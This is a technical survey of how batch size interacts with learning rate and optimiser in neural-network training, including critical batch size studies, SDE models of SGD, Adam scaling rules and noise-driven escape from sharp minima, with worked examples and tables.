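Larger language models usually train on more text, so it is hard to tell whether model size or the amount of text raises the critical batch size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues separated the two effects in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024). They trained transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text, using Adam and sequences of 512 tokens, and counted the steps that each batch size needed to reach a target loss. They kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the weights, so they could stop each run when it reached the target. A decaying learning rate would have required them to fix the length of each run in advance.

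When the training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the critical batch size grew as the parameter count to the power 0.47. The fitted formula gives about 985 sequences for 151 million parameters and 2,600 for 1.2 billion. With the text fixed at 3.07 billion tokens, the exponent was only 0.087, and the same increase in model size raised the critical size from about 960 to 1,150. Training a 302-million-parameter model on more text raised its critical size, as the fits suggest. Making a model deeper had the same effect as making it wider.

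This partly conflicts with the finding that the noise scale depends mainly on the loss. A larger model reaches a lower loss on the same text, so its critical batch size should be larger, but the measured increase is only about 20%. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why the critical batch size depends so weakly on model size for very wide networks. If the initial weights and learning rates are scaled suitably, training approaches a limit in which extra width no longer changes how it proceeds.

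### Measuring the critical size from a checkpoint

Training to a target loss at many batch sizes takes a lot of compute. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill and colleagues instead start from saved checkpoints of OLMo, a family of open language models. From each checkpoint, they train several branches with different batch sizes for 2 billion tokens each. When they multiply the batch size by k, they multiply the learning rate by √k. The critical batch size is the largest one whose final loss is at most 0.01 above that of any smaller batch size.

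For models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The simple noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and for the 7-billion-parameter model it did not follow the same trend.

They used the measurements to plan a batch-size warmup for the smaller model. The batch size started at 1,024 documents, doubled to 2,048 after 168 billion tokens, and doubled again after 503 billion. Pre-training used 608 billion tokens, and the learning rate then fell to zero over another 50 billion.

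| Schedule | Steps saved | Loss after pre-training | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1,024 | 0% | 2.6057 | 2.5486 |
| Warmup to 4,096 | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 |
| Fixed at 4,096 | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 |

The warmup run saved 43% of the steps and ended with the lowest loss, so it is a good schedule. But the comparison is weak evidence for the measured critical sizes. The batch of 4,096 was far above the critical size early on, yet it saved 75% of the steps and its final loss was only 0.002 higher than the small-batch run's, a fifth of the branching test's tolerance. On a set of question-answering tasks, the small-batch run did best and the fixed large-batch run did worst.

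### How the definition changes the answer

The steps-against-examples curve has two unknowns, so two well-tuned runs are enough for a first estimate. Suppose a model reaches a target loss in 50,000 steps with a batch of 256 and in 14,000 steps with a batch of 1,024. Substituting each run into S = S_min + E_min/B and subtracting one equation from the other gives E_min = 12.3 million examples, and then S_min = 2,000 steps.

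McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as the ratio of the two, which is 6,144 here. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues define it as the largest batch size that uses at most 20% more examples than a batch of 256. The batch of 256 uses 12.8 million examples, so the limit is 15.36 million, which the curve reaches at a batch of 1,536. The two definitions therefore give critical sizes that differ by a factor of four for the same two runs.

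| Source | Largest batch that counts as efficient |
|---|---|
| McCandlish and colleagues | Needs twice the minimum number of examples to reach a target |
| Zhang, Morwani and colleagues | Needs 20% more examples than an efficient small batch |
| Merrill and colleagues | Ends within 0.01 of the loss of smaller batches after 2 billion tokens |

A limit on the final loss can be much more lenient than a limit on the number of examples, because the loss falls slowly late in training. Suppose that after 300 billion tokens, more data could still lower the loss by 0.5, and that this amount shrinks as the number of tokens to the power −0.3. Another 2 billion tokens would then lower the loss by only 0.001, so a branch that learned nothing from them would still pass a test with a tolerance of 0.01. Under these assumptions, the test detects batch sizes and learning rates that damage the model, but not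 ones that only waste data. Aach and colleagues therefore consider it closer to a measure of the "maximum stable batch size". With the 20% definition, they found that the noise scale understates the critical size for generative tasks and overstates it for classification, but not by orders of magnitude.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a similar case. With 10.4 billion training tokens, the best loss varied by no more than 0.001 for batches between 256,000 and 1 million tokens and by 0.004 for 2 million, and the paper concludes that all of these batches were below the critical size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues' formula would put the critical size at about 0.9 million tokens for that much text. The models and optimisers differ, but the results need not conflict, since a training run can waste a fifth of its data and still end with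 nearly the same loss.

Differences in the amount of training data explain part of the remaining disagreement. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on about 24 billion tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of 1.3 million tokens. If the critical size keeps growing as the square root of the data, it would be about 6 million tokens after 500 billion tokens of training, still below Merrill and colleagues' 17 million.

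The critical batch size also depends on how performance is measured. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) reports a critical batch size of about 570 for a recommendation model when the target is a given loss or a given rate of finding the right item among ten suggestions. For measures that reward putting the right item at the very top, it was about a third of that.

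*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) defines the optimal batch size as the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data, which differs from all of these thresholds. On the curve above, the number of examples always rises with B, so the optimal batch would always be a single example. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) instead uses a three-term formula, which allows the optimal batch to be larger than one. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that the critical batch size does not determine the learning rate.

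### Why the optimiser matters

Most language models are trained with Adam, which rescales the gradient, and the simple noise scale does not account for this. Zhang, Li and colleagues studied the effect of such rescaling in a noisy quadratic model, which consists of many independent parabolas like the one at the start of this section. Their version has 10,000 directions with curvatures 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to 1/10,000. The per-example noise variance in each direction equals the curvature in that direction.

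With a small batch, noise limits the learning rate η, because reaching a low loss requires a low floor and therefore a small η. Doubling the batch halves the floor at a given η, so η can double and the run takes half as many steps. Once η approaches the stability limit set by the steepest direction, it cannot grow further. The number of steps then depends on how slowly the shallowest directions converge, and a larger batch hardly helps. The critical batch size lies between these two regimes.

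Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix that shrinks it in steep directions relative to shallow ones. If the matrix is H^(−p), a direction of curvature h behaves as if its curvature were h^(1−p). Its noise floor becomes

ηch^(−p) / (2B(2 − ηh^(1−p))),

where c is the per-example noise variance. With p = ½ and η = 1, the model gives:

| | Plain SGD | Preconditioned, p = ½ |
|---|---|---|
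| Smallest effective curvature | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Batch size for a noise floor of 0.01 | About 280 | About 5,100 |

The preconditioned run shrinks the error in the shallowest direction 100 times as fast, but it also amplifies the noise in thousands of shallow directions, so it needs a batch 18 times as large to reach the same floor. With a batch of 280, it would need a smaller η, about 0.06, to reach that floor, and would then converge only five or six times as fast as plain SGD. In this model, preconditioning therefore helps at any batch size, but it helps most with large batches, and it raises the critical batch size.

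Momentum gives no such gain with small batches, where it behaves like plain SGD with a different learning rate. It helps only once curvature limits the training speed, so it also raises the critical batch size. Averaging the weights over recent steps lowers the critical batch size, because it reduces the noise floor and lets a smaller batch achieve the same speed. The averaging in the 2024 language-model study may therefore have lowered its critical batch sizes.

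Zhang, Li and colleagues tested these predictions on image classifiers and a small transformer, with at least 100 tuning trials for each combination of model, optimiser and batch size. K-FAC, an optimiser that estimates a curvature matrix for each layer and multiplies the gradient by the inverse of that matrix, had the largest critical batch size in every case. Adam generally came next, followed by SGD with momentum and then plain SGD. For ResNet-32, the differences were much smaller when the target was training accuracy instead of validation accuracy.

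The model assumes that the noise variance equals the curvature, which is at best a rough description of real networks. The general argument doesn't require this equality. Any method that speeds up progress along shallow directions will also amplify their noise, and a larger batch is one way to offset that.

### Noise as a preconditioner

SignSGD moves every parameter by the same distance η, using only the sign of each gradient component to choose the direction. Many researchers study it as a simplified version of Adam. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, published in November 2026, shows that gradient noise turns SignSGD into a form of preconditioning.

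Suppose one component of the full gradient is G, and its per-example noise is Gaussian with standard deviation a. If G is small compared with the noise, the sign of the mini-batch gradient is nearly a coin toss, with a slight bias in the right direction. The average sign is approximately

0.8 × √B × G/a.

On average, SignSGD therefore divides each gradient component by the size of its noise. For example, two directions with curvatures 1 and 0.01, noise variances equal to those curvatures, and a distance of 0.1 from the minimum have gradients of 0.1 and 0.001, a ratio of 100. Their average signs at B = 1 are 0.08 and 0.008, a ratio of 10. This matches the preconditioner with p = ½, including its drawback that the effect of past noise fades more slowly than under SGD.

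The analysis applies this to a linear regression with infinitely many features, whose curvatures fall as j^(−q) for the jth feature. A second exponent, s, describes how quickly the features' contributions to the target fall, with larger values making the task easier. The critical size is the largest batch that keeps the final excess loss within a fixed factor of its value at B = 1, after retuning the learning rate. With α = s + 1/q and D training examples, it grows as

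D^(1 − 1/α) for SGD and D^(1 − 1/(2α)) for SignSGD,

or stays constant if the exponent is negative. For s = 1 and q = 4, the exponents are 0.2 and 0.6. With 1,000 times as much data, the critical batch grows 4-fold for SGD and 63-fold for SignSGD, so the number of steps grows 250-fold and 16-fold. On a harder task, with s = 0.3, the critical size does not grow at all for SGD and barely doubles for SignSGD.

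The result covers α below 1.5. In that range, the exponent for SGD is always below one third, while the exponent for SignSGD can reach almost two thirds. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.47 for language models trained with Adam, which is possible only under the SignSGD formula. This is suggestive at most, since the formulas are for linear regression and the experiments used transformers trained with Adam rather than SignSGD.

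In simulations of the regression, SignSGD had the largest critical batch size, followed by Adam and then SGD. SignSGD's advantage over SGD shrank when the noise was equal in all directions, or when the features were rotated so that the directions of curvature no longer matched individual parameters. For a language model with about 100 million parameters, a formula fitted to the loss curves at batch sizes of 64 and 128 predicted the curve at 256 well, for both SignSGD and Adam. This supports the predicted effect of batch size on the loss, but only over a fourfold range, and it does not measure the critical batch size.

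## Changing the batch size without changing the training path

Suppose a model trains well at batch size B, and more processors then become available, allowing a larger batch. One way to adjust the learning rate η is to scale it by the same factor as B. For small steps, this leaves the noise floor, η tr(Σ)/(4B), unchanged. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) that models SGD in continuous time extends this argument from the end of training to the whole run.

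### From the SGD update to an SDE

Write the SGD update as

w ← w − ηG − ηe,

where the error e has mean zero and covariance Σ/B. Define the training time t as the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far, so that each step takes a time η. During one step, the gradient moves the parameters by −G × η, and the noise adds a random displacement with covariance

η²Σ/B = (η/B)Σ × η.

The last factor is the elapsed time, so noise accumulates at a rate of (η/B)Σ per unit of time. The continuous process with the same drift and the same rate of noise is

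dw = −G dt + √(η/B) Σ^½ dW.

Here Σ^½ is the matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself, and W is Brownian motion, a random path whose change over a time dt is Gaussian with variance dt in every direction. The learning rate and batch size enter this equation only through their ratio, η/B.

The ratio also determines how much data the process uses. Training for time t takes t/η steps and therefore tB/η examples. The linear scaling rule multiplies B and η by the same factor k, which leaves both the SDE and the training time per epoch unchanged. For example, an epoch of 1.28 million images takes 5,000 steps at B = 256 and about 156 steps at B = 8,192. With learning rates of 0.1 and 3.2, respectively, both epochs last 500 units of training time.

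*Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler argument for the same rule. If the gradients hardly change over k small steps, those steps move the parameters about as far as one step that uses all k batches and a learning rate of kη.

An alternative is the square-root rule, which scales η as √B to keep the covariance of the noise in each step, η²Σ/B, constant. *Train longer, generalize better* proposed this rule for SGD in 2017. However, the rule shortens the training time covered by each epoch, measured as η times the number of steps. When the batch is k = 16 times larger, η rises fourfold but each epoch has one-sixteenth as many steps, so it covers only a quarter of the training time.

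### Early evidence for the linear rule

In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST digits and looked for the batch size with the highest test accuracy. When they changed η and kept the training time the same, the best batch size grew in proportion to η over two orders of magnitude. Test accuracy at the best batch size began to fall only above η ≈ 3, and they concluded that the steps were then too long for the SDE approximation to hold.

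They also derived a rule for momentum, which replaces η/B with η/(B(1 − β)), and the best batch sizes they measured agreed with it. The extra factor applies when the code adds each new gradient to β times the old sum. If the code keeps an average instead, by multiplying each new gradient by 1 − β before adding it, the ratio is η/B again.

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) compared whole training curves in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 followed nearly the same curve, plotted against epochs, with η = 0.001 and B = 128 as with η = 0.005 and B = 640. Varying the batch size between 128 and 640 at a fixed η also gave much the same curve as varying η fivefold at a fixed batch size. When they increased the batch size from 50, the linear rule reproduced the original curve more closely than the square-root rule did.

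They then measured the curvature at the end of training. In four-layer networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, a higher η/B went with lower sharpness and higher validation accuracy. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, they compared four schedules:

| Schedule | Sharpness | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant η and B | 19.5 | 0.056 | 88.2% |
| η alternates between two values | 11.0 | 0.054 | 90.2% |
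| B alternates between two values | 9.0 | 0.057 | 90.2% |
| η rises and falls linearly | 9.8 | 0.067 | 89.9% |

Raising the noise by increasing η or by decreasing B had a similar effect, as the SDE predicts. The link to the width of minima is less certain because the Fashion-MNIST networks used batch normalisation, which makes the output insensitive to the overall length of many weight vectors. Lengthening those vectors still lowers the measured curvature, and a larger η tends to lengthen them.

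Their theoretical explanation is also weak. It assumes that Σ = H at a minimum with zero loss, where Σ is in fact zero. It covers only how much loss the noise adds within a given minimum, not which minimum SGD reaches.

### ImageNet in an hour

Goyal and colleagues tested the rule at a much larger scale. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs at each batch size, with five runs per setting:

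| Batch size | Learning rate | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | 23.60% |
| 1,024 | 0.4 | 23.53% |
| 4,096 | 1.6 | 23.56% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | 23.74% |
| 16,384 | 6.4 | 24.79% |

The standard deviation between runs was about 0.1 percentage points for most settings. The result at 8,192 is therefore hard to distinguish from the baseline, but the result at 16,384 is clearly worse. Training took one hour with a batch of 8,192 on 256 processors, compared with 29 hours on eight processors.

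At a batch size of 8,192, the square-root rule gave an error of 26.22%, and leaving η at 0.1 gave 41.67%. Much of the extra error probably comes from insufficient training, because over the same 90 epochs the square-root run covers only 18% of the baseline's training time and the run with unchanged η only 3%. Halving or doubling the learning rate of 3.2 also raised the error, to 24.27% and 24.05% respectively.

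The rule did not work well on its own at the start of training, when the gradient changes quickly from step to step, so Goyal and colleagues raised η gradually from 0.1 to 3.2 over the first five epochs. The error was 24.84% without this warmup, and 25.88% when they held η at 0.1 for five epochs and then jumped to 3.2. They also computed batch-normalisation statistics over groups of 32 images at every batch size, because a different group size would have changed the loss function.

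Other networks reached the limit at smaller batch sizes. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) describes earlier work on AlexNet, a network without batch normalisation, in which the linear rule reduced accuracy by about 1% at a batch size of 1,024. Above 2,048, training diverged at the larger learning rates.

### Why Adam calls for a square root

Adam divides each gradient component by its recent root-mean-square size, which itself depends on the batch size. Suppose a component of the full gradient is G and its per-example noise has standard deviation a. If the noise in a mini-batch gradient is much larger than G, the root-mean-square size is about a/√B. Ignoring momentum, Adam then moves like SGD with a learning rate of

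η√B/a.

Under the linear rule, this effective learning rate must be proportional to B to keep the path the same, so Adam's own η must be proportional to √B.

Adam's averages need adjusting too. They cover roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps, and each step now uses k times as many examples. To average over the same amount of data, 1 − β must grow by a factor of k. Malladi and colleagues derive the full rule from an SDE for Adam, where β₁ controls the average gradient, β₂ controls the average squared gradient, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero:

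| Setting | Change when B becomes kB | Example for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| η | Multiply by √k | 0.001 → 0.002 |
| 1 − β₁ | Multiply by k | β₁: 0.9 → 0.6 |
| 1 − β₂ | Multiply by k | β₂: 0.999 → 0.996 |
| ε | Divide by √k | 10⁻⁸ → 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

The rule only works up to a certain batch size. If β₁ starts at 0.9, a tenfold larger batch reduces it to zero, and any larger batch makes it negative. The rule also fails once the batch is so large that G dominates the noise. The root-mean-square size then stops falling as B grows, and Malladi and colleagues show that no SDE approximation of this kind exists in that regime.

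They tested the rule on image classifiers and language models. On CIFAR-10, increasing the batch from 256 to 8,192 changed test accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. In the larger experiments, the differences were at most 1.5 points for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 0.5 in perplexity (the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token) for the language models. These gaps are small but larger than the 0.14 points that Goyal and colleagues found with SGD at the same batch size on ImageNet.

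### Language models with a batch of one

The same reasoning applies when the batch shrinks. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with batches from 4,096 sequences down to one. They found that the poor results previously reported for small batches came largely from leaving β₂ unchanged.

They describe the average by its half-life, the number of tokens after which a gradient's contribution has halved. With β₂ = 0.95, the half-life is 13.5 steps. For batches of 512 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, that is 14 million tokens, but for a batch of one it is only 28,000. Keeping the half-life constant in tokens requires

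new β₂ = (old β₂)^k.

Reducing the batch from 512 sequences to one gives k = 1/512 and β₂ = 0.9999. Malladi and colleagues' rule gives the same value to four decimal places. The two rules differ when the batch grows a lot, because Malladi and colleagues' rule can then give a negative β₂, while the power always stays positive.

Marek and colleagues tested this on an earlier experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had performed worse than batches of 128 and 256. Once they kept the half-life constant, small batches did as well as large ones. But their other results do not fit the square-root rule. In a model with 30 million parameters, β₁ = 0.9 worked well at every batch size. The best learning rate rose only about threefold between batches of 1 and 1,024, while the square-root rule predicts a factor of 32.

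These findings need not contradict Malladi and colleagues, whose square-root rule aims to reproduce a given run at another batch size. Marek and colleagues instead looked for the settings with the lowest final loss at each size. With a batch of one, a wide range of learning rates gave nearly the same loss, so the location of the optimum is weak evidence about the training path. Anyone who wants the best model rather than a copy of an existing run should therefore retune η after a large change in batch size.

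Small batches also reduced the advantage of complex optimisers. In the 30-million-parameter model, plain SGD, Adam and two other optimisers reached similar losses at a batch of one, and the gaps between them widened as the batch grew. Marek and colleagues then compared plain SGD at a batch of one, without momentum, with AdamW at a batch of 512:

- With 1.3 billion parameters, the two performed about equally. SGD had the benefit of a search over four learning rates, while AdamW used published settings that the researchers did not tune.
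- With 124 million parameters, they tuned the learning rate of every optimiser, and SGD did slightly worse than AdamW. Adam with a batch of one matched AdamW with a batch of 512.

On the smaller model, which gives the fairer comparison, SGD was competitive but not better. Marek and colleagues' explanation, that small steps do not overshoot in steep directions, fits the noisy quadratic model of the previous section. Training was slower, however, because batches of one or two sequences reduced the hardware's useful arithmetic by roughly 30 to 70%. Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps the processors fully busy.

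### Where SGD departs from the SDE

The one-parameter loss ½hx² shows how the linear rule fails. For this loss, the SDE gives x a stationary variance of ησ²/(2Bh), where σ² is the per-example noise variance. The exact value for SGD has 2 − ηh in place of the 2, so it is larger by a factor of

1/(1 − ηh/2).

The difference is about 5% at ηh = 0.1 and a factor of two at ηh = 1. With h = 1, σ² = 4 and η/B fixed at 0.1, the SDE makes the same prediction for every batch size, but SGD behaves differently:

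| | Learning rate | Average distance left after 30 examples | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDE | Any | 5.0% | 0.100 |
| SGD, B = 1 | 0.1 | 4.2% | 0.105 |
| SGD, B = 5 | 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.133 |
| SGD, B = 10 | 1.0 | 0% | 0.200 |
| SGD, B = 15 | 1.5 | 25% | 0.400 |

At B = 20, η reaches the stability limit of 2 and SGD never settles.

With many parameters, the error depends on the direction. If η = 0.044 in the line-fitting problem, ηh is about 1 along the steep direction and 0.011 along the shallow one. If we treat the noise as constant, the SDE is wrong by a factor of two in the steep direction but by only 0.6% in the shallow one. Two runs can therefore make the same progress along the shallow direction while fluctuating by different amounts along the steep one.

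The general theory guarantees accuracy only for small steps. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) proves that the SDE is a "weak approximation" of SGD: for any suitably smooth quantity, such as the squared length of the parameters, the average over many SGD runs differs from the average over many SDE paths by at most a constant times η. Individual paths need not match. The theorem doesn't give the constant for a real network, so we can't use it to determine whether η = 0.1 is small enough. The SDE for a given run is also not unique. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) derives two for SGD with the same rescaled η and B, and warns that some such models are more realistic than others.

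### Testing the SDE on a real network

Simulating the SDE directly would require the full gradient and the noise covariance at many closely spaced times. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a cheaper way. Their method, SVAG, draws two independent batches with gradients g₁ and g₂, and replaces the usual gradient with

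½(1 + s)g₁ + ½(1 − s)g₂, where s = √(2m − 1).

The two weights add up to 1, so the expected gradient is still G. Their squares add up to m, so the noise covariance is m times as large. SVAG then divides the learning rate by m, which keeps the noise per unit of time unchanged while each step covers 1/m as much time. For m = 5, the combination is 2g₁ − g₂, with a fifth of the learning rate. As m grows, SVAG converges to the SDE at the original η and B. Reducing η and B together cannot reach this limit, because a batch must contain at least one example.

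If the SDE describes a run well, increasing m should change nothing. In the one-parameter example with ηh = 1, however, the noise floor falls from 2 times the SDE's value at m = 1 (ordinary SGD) to 1.11 times at m = 5. The run at m = 5 needs five times as many steps as ordinary SGD and two gradients per step, so it takes ten times as much computation.

Li and colleagues found that SVAG and SGD followed each other closely on common image classifiers and reached the same test accuracy. Malladi and colleagues got a similar result for Adam with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. In those settings, neither the finite step length nor the exact shape of the noise had much effect on accuracy. When Li and colleagues replaced the mini-batch noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 89%.

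They derive a condition that the SDE must satisfy in networks with normalisation layers. If the loss does not depend on the length of w, every mini-batch gradient g is at right angles to w. By Pythagoras, a step then adds η²|g|² to the squared length of w, which is η(|G|² + tr(C)) per unit of time on average. In the SDE, the smooth drift at right angles to w adds nothing, and only η tr(C) remains. SGD therefore lengthens the weights faster than the SDE by a factor of

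1 + |G|²/tr(C) = 1 + B/(gradient noise scale).

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, eventually balances this growth. The resulting equilibrium is close to the SDE's only if B is well below the noise scale, so a single small-batch run can be used to predict the largest usable batch.

The linear rule can hold even when the SDE fails. If the per-example gradients did not depend on the parameters, SGD's total displacement would be −η/B times the sum of all the gradients it drew. Two runs that drew the same examples in the same order with the same η/B would then end at the same point, even if the noise was far from Gaussian. A failed SVAG test therefore casts doubt on the SDE but doesn't prove that the linear rule will fail.

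### Three regimes of SGD

In 2017, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that validation curves can differ even when the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, is held fixed. Starting from η = 0.1 and B = 50, they multiplied both by the same factor, and the curves separated once the factor was large enough. The effect was stronger with a smaller training set.

Sclocchi and Wyart (2023), in *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, explain this dependence on the training set. They analyse a linear classifier that starts with all its weights at zero and trains at a constant η until it fits every example by a fixed margin. One direction in the weights separates the classes correctly, and the others are irrelevant. They find three regimes:

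| Regime | Where it occurs | What determines the final weights |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-dominated | Small B, large η | η/B and the training set size |
| First-step-dominated | Large B, large η | η |
| Gradient descent | Small η/B | The margin |

In the noise-dominated regime, noise pushes the weights along irrelevant directions by an amount proportional to η/B. To fit every example despite this, the weights along the correct direction must grow to about (η/B)N^γ, where N is the size of the training set. The exponent γ is larger when more examples lie close to the boundary between the classes. The first step alone, however, already moves the weights by an amount proportional to η. If that exceeds (η/B)N^γ, the noise no longer matters. The boundary is therefore at

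B ∝ N^γ.

Sclocchi and Wyart call this a critical batch size, but it is where the η/B rule stops holding, not where larger batches stop saving steps.

The same three regimes appeared in deep networks trained with a small margin. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the boundary grew with the amount of training data N as N^0.2. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the estimates imply roughly N^0.4. With a larger margin, the MNIST exponent was also about 0.4. At these rates, ten times as much data would allow a batch about 1.6 to 2.5 times as large.

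Goyal and colleagues had looked for such an effect on ImageNet, but the largest batch that preserved accuracy did not noticeably change with five times as many images. With exponents of 0.2 and 0.4, the expected increase is only a factor of 1.4 to 1.9, which would be easy to miss when each batch size tested is twice the last. Smith and Le found that the batch size with the highest test accuracy grew in proportion to N above 20,000 images, but that batch size need not be the largest one for which the rule holds.

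Sclocchi and Wyart trained their networks without warmup, momentum or learning-rate decay. Warmup makes the first steps smaller, so it might move the boundary, but they did not test this.

### A procedure for changing the batch size

The steps below move a working run from batch size B to kB. They also apply when k is less than 1.

1. **Express the schedule in examples.** Keep the total number of examples the same, as well as the points at which η rises or falls. If the network uses batch normalisation, keep the number of examples in each normalisation group.

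2. **Choose the starting rule.** For SGD, with or without momentum, multiply η by k and leave the momentum constant alone. For Adam, multiply η by √k and adjust β₂ to keep its half-life constant in tokens or examples. To follow the original path as closely as possible, change β₁ and ε according to the table above. If the goal is only a good final loss, start with the old β₁. AdamW shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ at each step, where λ is the weight-decay constant, so keeping the shrinkage per example the same requires multiplying λ by √k.

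3. **Check the limits before training.** Estimate the gradient noise scale from the existing run. If kB is close to it or above it, neither rule has much support. For SGD, also compare the new η with 2 divided by the sharpness. For large k, raise η gradually from its old value over the first few epochs.

4. **Log against examples, not steps.** Record the training loss, the loss on held-out data, the length of the weights, and the squared gradient lengths at two batch sizes, which give |G|² and tr(Σ). Measure both runs at the same points. Repeat the original run with at least one other random seed to see how much these quantities vary by chance.

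5. **Compare the curves early.** A gap during warmup is normal. In Goyal and colleagues' runs, the curve for 8,192 images started higher and closely matched the baseline after about 20 epochs, but the curve for 16,384 stayed apart throughout. A gap that persists after warmup and exceeds the variation between seeds means that the runs have parted.

6. **Look for the cause.** If the loss spikes or oscillates, the steps are probably too long. If the weights of a normalised network grow to a different length, the batch may be too close to the noise scale. A short run at half the new batch size, with η reduced by the same rule, helps to locate the limit: if it follows the original curve, the limit lies between the two sizes.

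7. **Check the number format when the batch shrinks.** Smaller learning rates produce smaller updates, which can disappear when the code rounds the weights. Marek and colleagues found that 16-bit weights needed random rounding, up or down with probabilities that preserve the average, to come close to the results with 32-bit weights.

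## Estimating when noise carries SGD out of a sharp valley

Noise keeps SGD moving around the bottom of a valley. Now and then, several errors in a row push the parameters uphill, and if the parameters cross the surrounding barrier, they descend on the other side. In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers calculated how long a particle jostled by heat takes to escape a valley like this. The SDE of the previous section lets us apply his calculation to SGD.

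### The escape law in one dimension

Take a loss L(x) with a minimum at a and the top of a barrier at b. The barrier height is ΔL = L(b) − L(a), and the curvatures at the two points are h_a and h_b, the second of which is negative. The SDE is

dx = −L′(x) dt + √(2D) dW, where D = ησ²/(2B),

and σ² is the per-example noise variance, which we assume for now to be the same everywhere.

Imagine a large number of runs, with density p(x). The gradient carries them downhill, and noise spreads them from crowded regions to empty ones. Their net flow to the right is

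J = −L′p − Dp′ = −D e^(−L/D) × (the derivative of e^(L/D) p).

If no run could leave the valley, J would be zero and p would be proportional to e^(−L/D). When escapes are rare, p still has nearly this shape inside the valley, and a small constant flow J crosses the barrier. Integrating from a to a point beyond the barrier that no run has reached yet gives

J × (the integral of e^(L/D)) = D e^(L(a)/D) p(a).

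Almost all of the integral comes from the region around the barrier top, where L is close to an upside-down parabola, so it is about e^(L(b)/D) √(2πD/|h_b|). The share of runs inside the valley is p(a) √(2πD/h_a). Dividing J by this share gives the escape rate, and the inverse of the rate is the average wait:

τ = 2π/√(h_a|h_b|) × e^(ΔL/D).

The wait τ is in units of training time, so the number of steps is τ/η. The exponent, 2BΔL/(ησ²), depends on the barrier height ΔL but not on the valley's curvature, which affects only the factor multiplying the exponential.

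With many parameters, that factor also depends on how the sideways curvatures at the barrier compare with those in the valley. If the curvature at the barrier is half that in the valley along 20 sideways directions, the escape time is about 1,000 times shorter. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes such a correction when fitting escape times in linear networks.

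### Noise that grows with the curvature

If the noise variance equals the curvature h, as the classical argument for cross-entropy suggests, the exponent becomes

2BΔL/(ηh).

The table uses ΔL = 0.1 and η = 0.1, and assumes that the barrier top is as curved as the valley floor:

| Curvature | Batch size | Exponent | Average wait in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 2,300 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 350,000 |
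| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 billion |

Doubling the batch size makes SGD take about 150 times as long to escape the valley. Reducing the curvature from 4 to 1 makes it take 13 million times as long, but if σ² were 4 everywhere, the same reduction would make it take only four times as long.

Noise can't be exactly proportional to curvature all the way up, however. The curvature is positive at the bottom and negative at the top, so it passes through zero in between. With no noise at that point, a continuous path could never get past it. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, use the curvature of the valley floor for part of the climb and that of the barrier top for the rest. Their exponent is

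(2BΔL/η) × (s/h_a + (1 − s)/|h_b|),

where s, between 0 and 1, depends on the path. With s = ½, |h_b| = 1 and a batch of 10, the exponent is 12.5 for a valley of curvature 4 and 20 for one of curvature 1. The waits then differ by a factor of about 1,800. And however sharp the valley is, the exponent never falls below 10, because the upper half of the climb takes place in weak noise.

### Experiments on noise direction and waiting times

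*The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* tests whether the direction of the noise matters when its total size is fixed. Zhu, Wu and colleagues measure "escaping efficiency" by how fast the expected loss rises just after SGD starts from a minimum. This rate is proportional to tr(HΣ). If all the curvature lies in 100 of 10,000 directions, noise spread equally over all directions puts only 1% of its variance there. Noise with the same total variance, confined to those 100 directions, raises the loss 100 times as fast.

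This measures only the initial rise in loss. In a bowl-shaped valley, the loss then levels off at the noise floor, which does not depend on the noise's direction. The Kramers exponent gives a better reason to expect direction to affect escape, because it contains only the variance along the escape route. Spreading a fixed total variance over 100 times as many directions multiplies the exponent by 100.

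In their main experiment, they trained a network with 11,330 parameters on 1,200 clothing images, 200 of which had random labels. After 3,000 steps of full-gradient descent, the network fitted every image. They then continued from that point with different kinds of noise, at the same learning rate:

| Noise after the switch | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.2% |
| Equal in every direction, same total variance as SGD's | 66.2% |
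| SGD's variance for each parameter, without the covariances | 66.4% |
| Only along the steepest direction of the Hessian | 68.9% |
| SGD with a batch of 20 | 68.8% |

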